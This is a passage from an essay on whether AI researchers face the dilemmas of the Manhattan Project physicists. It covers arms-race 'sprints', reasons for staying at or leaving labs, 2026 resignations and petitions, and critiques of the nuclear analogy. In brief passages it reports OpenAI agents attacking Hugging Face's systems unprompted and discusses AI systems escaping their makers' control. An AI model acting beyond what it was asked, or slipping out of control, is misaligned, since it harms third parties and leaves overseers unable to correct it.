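Belfield uses the word "sprint" for a crash programme that people justify by saying a rival is racing too, and his first example is the Manhattan Project. Germany decided against its own sprint in June 1942, and he gives three reasons. Armaments minister Albert Speer and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Arms factories needed the workers and raw materials. And Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the German side, could not rule out that fission would ignite the atmosphere. Roosevelt had approved the American programme only the previous October, so the Manhattan Project had no serious competitor for most of its existence.

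The second example is the "missile gap". The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. In November the Gaither Report, a study for the American government, warned that the Soviets were pulling ahead. The Air Force and the CIA expected them to have several hundred missiles by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers before they could retaliate. Ellsberg, then at RAND, a think tank that advised the Air Force, worked on preventing such an attack. In 1961, by his account, a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four. The United States had about forty. Khrushchev had been bluffing when he boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages".

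Ellsberg described analysts who worked seventy-hour weeks on secret studies and thought they understood the danger better than the President did. He and a colleague, both in their late twenties, declined to join RAND's generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect. Belfield had heard people in AI say the same about their pensions. The resemblance doesn't prove the AI people wrong, since people in a real emergency might skip their pensions too. But the RAND analysts were working on the wrong problem even though they were brilliant and sincere.

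Belfield thinks the main effect of both sprints was to bring dangerous weapons forward, the bomb by perhaps a decade and large missile forces by about five years. He also wonders whether international control might have had a better chance if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in March 1953. These are guesses, and the decade depends on his assumption that the United States would not have paid for a sprint in peacetime, which is plausible but hard to check. He has better support for his claim that the Soviets caught up in four years partly because their spies had taken so much from the Manhattan Project. If so, the American sprint also sped up the Soviet program.

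At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American GDP in a year. Belfield estimated that an AGI sprint taking the same share would cost about $84 billion, which implies a GDP of $21 trillion, roughly the 2020 level. American GDP passed $30 trillion in 2025, so the same share is now at least $120 billion. In February 2026 Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending that year, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, forecast $175 billion to $185 billion. Together, the two companies planned to spend about three times the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, though some of that money buys warehouses and ordinary cloud servers, and some of it goes abroad.

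Belfield had imagined scientists persuading a government to fund a crash program, as Szilard and Einstein tried to do in their letter to Roosevelt. Private companies have reached that scale of spending without any such appeal.

### Three lessons and the objections to them

His first lesson is that people should be highly confident a rival is already sprinting before they call for a sprint or join one. Possible signs include top researchers who suddenly stop publishing, large purchases of computing power, and government spending. He thinks finding better ways to collect this evidence is urgent.

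The second is to be careful about secrecy, because it helped both mistakes go unchallenged. Rotblat could not tell his colleagues why he was leaving, and officials classified the 1961 missile estimate above Top Secret. Ellsberg wrote that "my clearances had been my undoing", since they gave him access to secret estimates that were wrong and made him feel he belonged to a select group. Belfield accepts that some secrecy is needed to keep dangerous knowledge from opponents. His point still counts against the sealed-off project Aschenbrenner describes, where researchers would have to take the government's word for how close China was.

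The third lesson is that scientists should not give up their power easily, because a sprint needs experts to argue for it and then do the work. Belfield's modern example is lethal autonomous weapons. He cites a survey in which AI researchers overwhelmingly opposed working on them, and says this opposition has slowed the United States down, though a survey can't establish that.

In the comments under the essay, one reader objected that Belfield was judging with hindsight, because the physicists in 1939 had to weigh the possibility that a murderous regime would get the bomb first. Belfield agreed and pointed out that he had called them "arguably right, ex ante" to join. He was interested in the fact that neither build-up stopped when the truth came out, in 1944 and 1961.

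This is a bigger concession than he seems to notice. Nobody in 1939 could have been highly confident that Germany was sprinting for a bomb, so his first lesson would have ruled out starting the project, a decision he defends. With Hitler as the rival, a modest chance of a German sprint was enough to justify starting. The essay makes a better case for checking again once the work is under way, and for stopping if the reason for it is gone. Another reader added that other scientists at Los Alamos had the same information as Rotblat, and that people who have invested heavily in a project are less likely to abandon it. Belfield thought stopping a sprint was probably harder than not starting one.

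A third commenter objected that two chosen cases prove no pattern. Governments also underestimate their rivals. For example, American officials expected the Soviets to need about a decade to build a bomb. Belfield admitted that he had not shown which error is more common. He had meant to give people a memorable story, so that one day they would stop and ask whether they were "in an Ellsberg situation". He does have other examples, including one in which the Soviets overestimated their rival. In the 1970s they built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because they assumed that the United States was cheating on its promise to give such weapons up, although President Nixon had shut the American programme down.

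The last objection was that the physicists had used their power very effectively, but for the wrong goal. Belfield replied that experts should not join in calling for a sprint merely because they think it will happen anyway, and that they need not stay once they know there is no race and they have no influence. In 1949 Oppenheimer, Fermi and others opposed the hydrogen bomb, lost, and continued to take part. Ellsberg believed that his own father, who designed factories, was the only person to quit the programme over the bomb. His father, too, kept his reasons secret.

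Belfield's first test has mixed results when applied to AI today. OpenAI and Anthropic are clearly racing each other, because they sell competing products, and Chinese companies are competing with them too. Whether the Chinese government is also sprinting towards superintelligence is a separate question, and the one that matters most for an American government project.

### "Someone else will build it"

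If the race between the labs is real, people in it need some other reason to stop, or a good reason to go on. In August 2023 the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen gave a talk, *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, to an audience of AI workers before a private screening of the film. He said he had asked a senior person at an AI start-up, who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50%, why they worked there. They replied, "In the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". It may have been a joke, but Nielsen had often heard people give reasons for staying that struck him as self-serving.

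Nielsen sketched four kinds of moral choice from the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, and Nielsen took them as a warning that people who care deeply and act bravely can still do great harm. Robert Wilson joined out of a considered fear of Nazi Germany, thought half-heartedly about leaving when Germany surrendered, and regretted staying. Oppenheimer was driven by the same fear, mixed with ambition. Rotblat left, although he did not expect this to affect the project.

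Nielsen thinks Rotblat's example refutes the idea that it is fine to take part in something you cannot stop. Rotblat's departure from the project in 1944 began a line of thought that led to the Pugwash Conferences and to work on arms control. But Szilard stayed until the end of the war and also went to the first Pugwash conference, so leaving early was not necessary for that kind of influence. Still, Rotblat could not have known when he left what his decision would lead to, which is a reason to distrust anyone who is sure that leaving is pointless.

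Tallarita found the same idea throughout Rhodes's book. In their 1940 memorandum Frisch and Peierls wrote that the bomb would probably kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it. They recommended building it anyway, because Germany might be doing so and the only effective reply would be a counter-threat. Chadwick realised in the spring of 1941 that the bomb was inevitable and started taking sleeping pills. He said 28 years later that he had taken them every night since. He went on to lead the British mission to the Manhattan Project.

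Tallarita says that if the bomb or superintelligence is inevitable, there is no point in asking whether one should build it. That goes too far, because it would still be undecided when it is built and how carefully. Inevitability lessens one person's responsibility only if, were they to leave, somebody equally able and careful would do the same work at about the same time. This may well be true of a typical engineer at a lab with many applicants. It is much less likely to be true of the leading researchers, who cannot consistently say that they make AI safer by staying and also that nothing would change if they left.

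Even when it is true that someone else would do the work, that settles only how much harm a person would prevent by leaving. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who needs work and hates chemical and biological weapons. He is offered a job developing them, and if he refuses, someone more enthusiastic will take it. A person who counts only consequences will tell George to accept. Williams thought it also mattered that George himself would be making the weapons.

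The argument can also be self-fulfilling. If the staff of every lab carry on because they expect the others to, they will all be right, and nobody will stop. One researcher who quits then changes little, but that excuses only a refusal to stop alone. Anyone who uses this excuse has good reason to want an agreement for all the labs to slow down together, and some duty to help bring one about.

Dario Amodei has a more ambitious reason for staying. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that careful people can change how everyone else builds AI. He founded Anthropic on the theory that a company with good safety practices would push its competitors to copy them. When a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in it. He admits the strategy works best for the company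 in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

That last condition matters because the physicists had one too. They joined to get the bomb before Hitler, and when that reason disappeared, nearly all of them found another reason to stay. Amodei's condition is harder to test. A spy could find out whether Germany had a bomb project, but Amodei does not say, where he states his condition, what evidence would convince him that safe AI is impossible.

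Two other motives for staying are harder to argue with because people rarely offer them as arguments. One is that the work is absorbing, as Oppenheimer and Rotblat both said of the bomb. Ellsberg called the sense of knowing more than the generals an "enlivening burden". The other is disbelief. Tallarita read about the dangers of superintelligence in 2015 and has worried his friends with them for years, yet he admits that they have not meaningfully affected his own life choices. Neither motive justifies staying, but they may explain why so many people accept weak arguments for it.

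### What AI workers did in 2026

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that several safety researchers publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February. In July, employees tried a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It explained that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. One signer, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared AI that builds better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

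The letter opened with 1,134 signatures and had more than 1,300 by September, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The final version of Szilard's petition had 70, mostly from people without much power. The 2026 signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Their seniority made the letter hard to ignore, but it is strange for people who run the labs to ask the government for a way to slow them down. They asked only for the option to slow down and did not promise to use it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like the labs to start designing mechanisms for slowing down without waiting for the government.

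On 8 September Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they trusted no one else to be as responsible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He called the safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake, and said that private companies should not be making this decision alone (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

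Coxon left the industry two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. The timing makes it harder to accuse him of seeking money, though it does not make him right about the risk. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

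Two people who still worked at Anthropic then agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (getting AI systems to want what their developers intend), wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the more senior the employee, the more worried they are. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

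The following weekend, Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His two reasons, which did not include Coxon, were that AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face's systems without anyone asking them to. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but by 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed outside evaluators inside each lab, then common limits among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

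Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but did not want the industry to police itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf also argued that none of this is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. His objection to self-policing applies most to the later steps, where a leading company would help set limits for its competitors, and less to letting evaluators in, which requires Anthropic to give up some of its own privacy.

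By October, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Maria Curi, 2026) described a rebellion by elite researchers that was reshaping both companies. It is hard to say which tactic achieved what. Amodei had signed the July letter and took at least the name of his plan from it. Nolan connects the letter with the companies' decisions to pause some training while they investigated what their models had done, but the incidents were an obvious reason to pause. The White House has since agreed with China on an incident hotline, a small part of what the signers wanted. The race did not stop, and OpenAI began training a much stronger model on 28 August, a month after the letter.

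Coxon's resignation had more visible effects than Rotblat's, mainly because he could say why he was leaving. Those effects also depended on people who stayed. Without Hubinger and Marks, the companies could have treated him as one unhappy former employee. Staying gave those two credibility, and it gave Amodei the power to let evaluators in. It also means all three are still helping to build the technology they warn about. The physicists who stayed on after 1944 achieved far less by staying, since Franck's report and Szilard's petition did not change how the United States used the bomb.

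## The view that the comparison does not hold

Aschenbrenner and Belfield draw opposite lessons from the physicists, but both assume that building AI is enough like building the bomb for the physicists' experience to apply. Many specialists in nuclear policy and the history of science doubt this. Most of them are arguing about policy, such as whether the world needs an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and they say much less about what an individual researcher should do. A difference between AI and the bomb that makes a treaty proposal unworkable may leave a researcher's duties unchanged or even increase them.

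The historian Joseph Martin and the philosopher of science Marta Halina made an early version of this case in 2019, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. They argued that AI lacked the Manhattan Project's settled science, clear technical goal, rare concentration of experts, enormous funding and fear of Hitler. The point about funding is out of date, because the largest technology companies now spend more than the Manhattan Project did, and no researcher's duties depended on funding.

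### A weapon and a general-purpose technology

In *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023), Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who later joined OpenAI, says he thinks AI carries a fundamentally different kind of risk from the bomb. A bomb can only destroy, so a more powerful one is always more dangerous, while AI can help with almost any goal. He points out that a more capable self-driving car is also a safer one. In other fields the same advance helps both attackers and defenders. Hackers can use AI to find flaws in software, and the companies that sell the software can use AI to fix those flaws first. He doesn't know which side gains more, though he sees one advantage for defenders, since AI could check the obscure parts of a program that nobody has time to check now.

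Fission had civilian uses too, as Barak grants. The letter that Szilard prepared for Einstein mentioned "vast amounts of power" and new radium-like elements before it mentioned bombs. But Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that a fairly sharp line can separate civilian nuclear programmes from weapons work. A country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, and the United States has arrangements with nearly 50 countries that rely on this. The line is not quite as sharp as they suggest, because France extracts plutonium for use in its power stations. They see no such line in AI, where a system that helps chemists find drugs might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

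AI has both peaceful and military uses, which is a serious problem for anyone drafting a treaty. It also complicates a researcher's decision. Refusing to build AI, unlike refusing to build a bomb, may also delay new medicines, so it is harder to recommend Rotblat's choice to everyone who works on AI. People at Los Alamos also knew what their product was for, whereas AI engineers can contribute to wars indirectly, as the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares notes in *AI's Oppenheimer moment?*. It gives the example of Ukraine, which has adapted computer vision that companies developed for commercial purposes. An AI engineer therefore can't settle the matter by choosing a peaceful employer, and has to keep asking what else the system could do.

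AI also has no agreed end point. Martin and Halina write that by 1942 physicists had done the hard scientific work and faced the complicated but clear problem of how to pack enough of the right atoms into a small enough space. After the first test, everyone on the project knew they had succeeded. AI researchers did not understand the principles of intelligence and could not agree on how they would recognise AGI, so a crash programme looked like a gamble. The labs have since built very capable systems without settling either question, which weakens the argument as advice about funding.

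Barak makes a related point that has held up better. Reading Rhodes, he noticed that the bomb, though hard to build, was easy to predict. Physicists estimated the critical mass of uranium-235 with pen and paper, and they roughly predicted how plutonium would behave before anyone had made any. AI researchers can forecast scores on particular tests in the near future, but not what those scores will mean in practice. Barak worries that people fill this gap with opinion polls of scientists and mistake them for measurements.

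Szilard could tell Roosevelt roughly what a uranium bomb would do, but Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is a judgement that nobody can check the way physicists could check Frisch and Peierls's calculations. A researcher who has a duty to warn the public must therefore also be honest about how uncertain the warning is. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's security centre, CISAC, gives another reason for care. It compares AI with nuclear winter rather than nuclear war, and warns that equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

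The lack of a clear end point also removes a common reason for delay. Some of Rotblat's colleagues put off the debate about the bomb, but they had a test to wait for. AI researchers have no single test that will show they have finished, so someone who plans to think about the consequences once the technology works may never notice that it does.

### A wartime project and a private industry

In the 1930s, refugees from central Europe gave the United States an unusually large share of the world's best physicists, and during the war nearly all of the relevant ones worked toward one goal. Martin and Halina contrast this with AI, where experts work for many companies that want to make money. According to Klyman and Piliero, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. Martin and Halina supposed that many people who called for a Manhattan Project for AI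 would be "aghast" at sending a country's experts to a remote laboratory under strict secrecy, but five years later Aschenbrenner proposed something close to that.

The difference is mostly bad for governments, because they have less control over the technology. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a round table at which participants said that the US government has only limited influence over the direction of AI research, whereas it had led the research on the bomb.

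AI researchers lack several excuses that the Manhattan Project physicists had. The physicists worked under military secrecy during a world war, and Groves could decide whether Truman saw their petition. AI researchers can change employers or turn down a project without being accused of treason, and Jacob Coxon could publicly explain why he was leaving Anthropic. Confidentiality agreements and unvested shares may discourage them, but they are much freer than Rotblat was, which makes staying more of a choice. They also have less power in one respect. The staff of a single AI company can stop only their own company's work, whereas everyone at Los Alamos together could have stopped the American bomb.

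Martin and Halina compared worries about AI with the fear of a Nazi bomb and thought they did not "quite reach that scale." Many people in the field would now disagree, some because they fear China and others because they fear AI itself. These two fears lead to different duties, however strong they are. Fear of China is a reason to build faster, as fear of Hitler was, but fear of AI is a reason to slow down.

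### Release, misuse and copying

Martin and Halina found one real similarity. The physicists foresaw much of what the bomb would do to world politics but had little say in how the government used it, and Martin and Halina expect the same to happen with AI. Their example is the Franck Report, but they make its opposition to using the bomb sound more absolute than it was, since Franck's committee left room for using it on Japan later.

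The comparison is weaker today for the people at the top. Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and that writers have neglected what the analogies get wrong about command and control, safety and the Manhattan Project itself. She also thinks the government needs time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. But she finds one part of the analogy useful. In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear launch, and she compares this with the position of Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who as heads of companies make decisions about releasing models that could eventually harm millions. She thinks this draws attention to the danger of leaving such decisions to one person. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear states require more than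 one person to agree.

The analogy fails because a president who orders a launch knows the target, while a company that releases a model hands it to millions of people with purposes of their own. Gibbons quotes a *Foreign Affairs* essay whose two writers see no nuclear equivalent to "the public release of a generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability".

This makes the companies more responsible than the physicists were, at least for the decision to release. The physicists handed their bombs to the Army, whereas an AI company decides whether to offer a model, who may use it and what it should refuse to do. The company can also withdraw the model later if it has kept the weights private. Anthropic and OpenAI used this kind of power when they restricted access to their findings about cryptography. An executive who shares Gibbons's worry about sole authority could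 give someone else the right to block a release. An ordinary engineer may have no more say than Szilard did, but people who test a model before release are in a better position, because a company that ignores their results does so knowingly.

The atomic bombs killed people because they worked as their designers intended. Most of the harms Gibbons lists, including biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and market manipulation, require a user who wants to cause them. We normally put most of the blame on that user. But a developer who could foresee the misuse shares some of that blame, and Klyman and Piliero explain why misuse of openly released models is easy to foresee. Anyone can cheaply remove the usual safeguards by fine-tuning, which means giving a finished model extra training on data they choose.

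If an AI system acts in ways nobody wanted, there may be no user to blame. Nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, for example. The bombing of Hiroshima depended on Truman, Stimson, Groves and a bomber crew, any of whom might in principle have refused. An AI system can get out of control without anyone giving an order, so its developers would be more directly responsible for the damage than Oppenheimer was for Hiroshima. The closest wartime parallel is the worry that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists at Los Alamos could calculate that it would not, but AI developers have no comparable calculation.

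Software is also much easier to spread than a bomb. Both technologies depend on something scarce, enriched uranium or plutonium in one case and advanced chips in the other, and Klyman and Piliero say the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power for AI. This scarcity gives governments some control over who can train the best models, but very little over a model once its developer has published it, because anyone can copy it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) makes the same distinction, and says AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences rather than its physics. Klyman and Piliero conclude that governments should regulate behaviour where they cannot contain the technology, and cite the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies kept their ships but restrained their manoeuvres.

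After 1945, many Manhattan Project physicists campaigned for international control of uranium. Researchers who publish a model's weights are making an unusually final decision, because they have nothing similar left to control if they regret it.

Barak sees less room for restraint in building AI than in using it. He argues that the cost of a new technology falls so quickly that something impossible becomes inevitable within a few years. The Manhattan Project was so expensive mainly because it was rushed, often trying all the available methods at once in case some failed. He expects that without the project, several countries would have built the bomb at about the same time, a few years later, and he thinks a pause in AI would also be unlikely to make a long-term difference. But nobody could have known in 1945 that only nine countries would have nuclear weapons 75 years later and that none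 would have used one in war since Nagasaki. Barak credits this to people's decisions rather than the technology. His argument doesn't rule out slowing down if Amodei is right that an extra year or two would make AI much safer.

### Whether the technologies have to be alike

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, offers the best general reply to the critics. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), she reviewed 43 works that take lessons for AI from nuclear history. She accepts most of the differences between the two technologies, but finds that scholars often use the comparison in ways that don't depend on close similarity. It gives them a vocabulary for thinking about rivalry, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss because governments once considered similar ones, and shows them what to avoid. For example, one study in her review concludes that the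 Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The study warns against AI proposals that would lock in one country's lead.

Hatz defends the comparison as a guide to policy, but her reply works even better for ethics. Two people building quite different things can be in the same moral position if both know more than the public about a serious danger, are helping to create it, and cannot count on controlling what happens next. The Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project veterans founded in November 1945, still holds that "scientists, engineers, and other technically trained people" have an ethical obligation to see that their work benefits humankind, a statement that is not specific to nuclear work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control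 to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) acknowledges that the nuclear analogy is imperfect but calls on AI researchers to act on it anyway.

Under this defence, the history does little to establish the duty, because a duty that general would hold even if Szilard had never lived. The history does add evidence about how people in this position behave and which of their efforts work, but there isn't much of it. Hatz cites two scholars who point out that the bomb is a single case, and a study by Katja Grace which found that Szilard's efforts had at best limited or ambiguous success. One case is enough to make a researcher doubt that the hard questions can wait, but it can't show that warning the government or resigning usually does any good.

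Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI with the electrical grid. The grid grew piece by piece, mostly in private hands at first, while people argued about who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. They say little about engineers' duties under this comparison, but these would probably include following safety standards, reporting faults, and not lobbying against sensible rules. Most AI employees could do all of this now, without having to appeal to the president as Szilard did. The grid is a poor guide, however, to a technology that might escape its makers' control. How closely an AI researcher needs to follow Szilard's example depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which can't be determined by analogy.

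### The charge of flattery

Another objection is that people like the comparison because it makes them look important. Martin and Halina say that those who invoke the Manhattan Project "aim to borrow the authority" of a famous success. They had projects in mind, but the charge also fits individuals. Aschenbrenner's remark about going down in history like Szilard, Oppenheimer and Teller referred to the few hundred people, mostly in San Francisco or at the AI labs, who he thought understood what was coming. The technology writer M.G. Siegler wants to retire the idea that AI is the new nuclear weapon. He says Altman keeps it alive by talking about the Manhattan Project, as do magazines that compare Altman to Oppenheimer. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) discuss why AI's leading figures are so fond of the comparison.

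The comparison can also let people claim the importance of the Manhattan Project scientists without sharing their guilt. In 2023 Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, a software company that works for the military, wrote in the *New York Times* that AI had reached its Oppenheimer moment. The Center for Data Innovation's *No, We Aren't in an Oppenheimer Moment for AI* (2023) objected that recent advances in AI were not on a par with the atomic bomb. Project Ploughshares instead complained that Karp avoided any deep reflection on accountability and went on to call for American AI weapons. It also quoted Altman's regret that the film *Oppenheimer* would not inspire children to become physicists. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, took the comparison more seriously. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), when an interviewer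 asked if he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer, he called for an international body to govern AI. That policy is reasonable, but it does not answer the question about him personally.

A flattering comparison can still be right, and this one seems flattering only to people who know part of the history. Oppenheimer helped persuade the government not to hold a demonstration of the bomb, and Rotblat thought most of his colleagues were content to let others decide how their work was used. The physicists who later argued for arms control were also open to suspicion. In a review of a new history of Cold War science, *Strange Stability*, Matias (2026) notes that Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin had lucrative contracts with weapons makers, and that later scientist-activists did not realise this. He also advises watching who gets to define words such as "safety" and "alignment", because insiders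 once defined "stability".

Focusing on the famous scientists is also misleading. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and hardly any of them ever had a choice like Szilard's or Oppenheimer's. Most people who work on AI have more in common with the junior chemists and the technician who signed Szilard's petition, at some risk to their jobs, without knowing whether anyone in power would read it.
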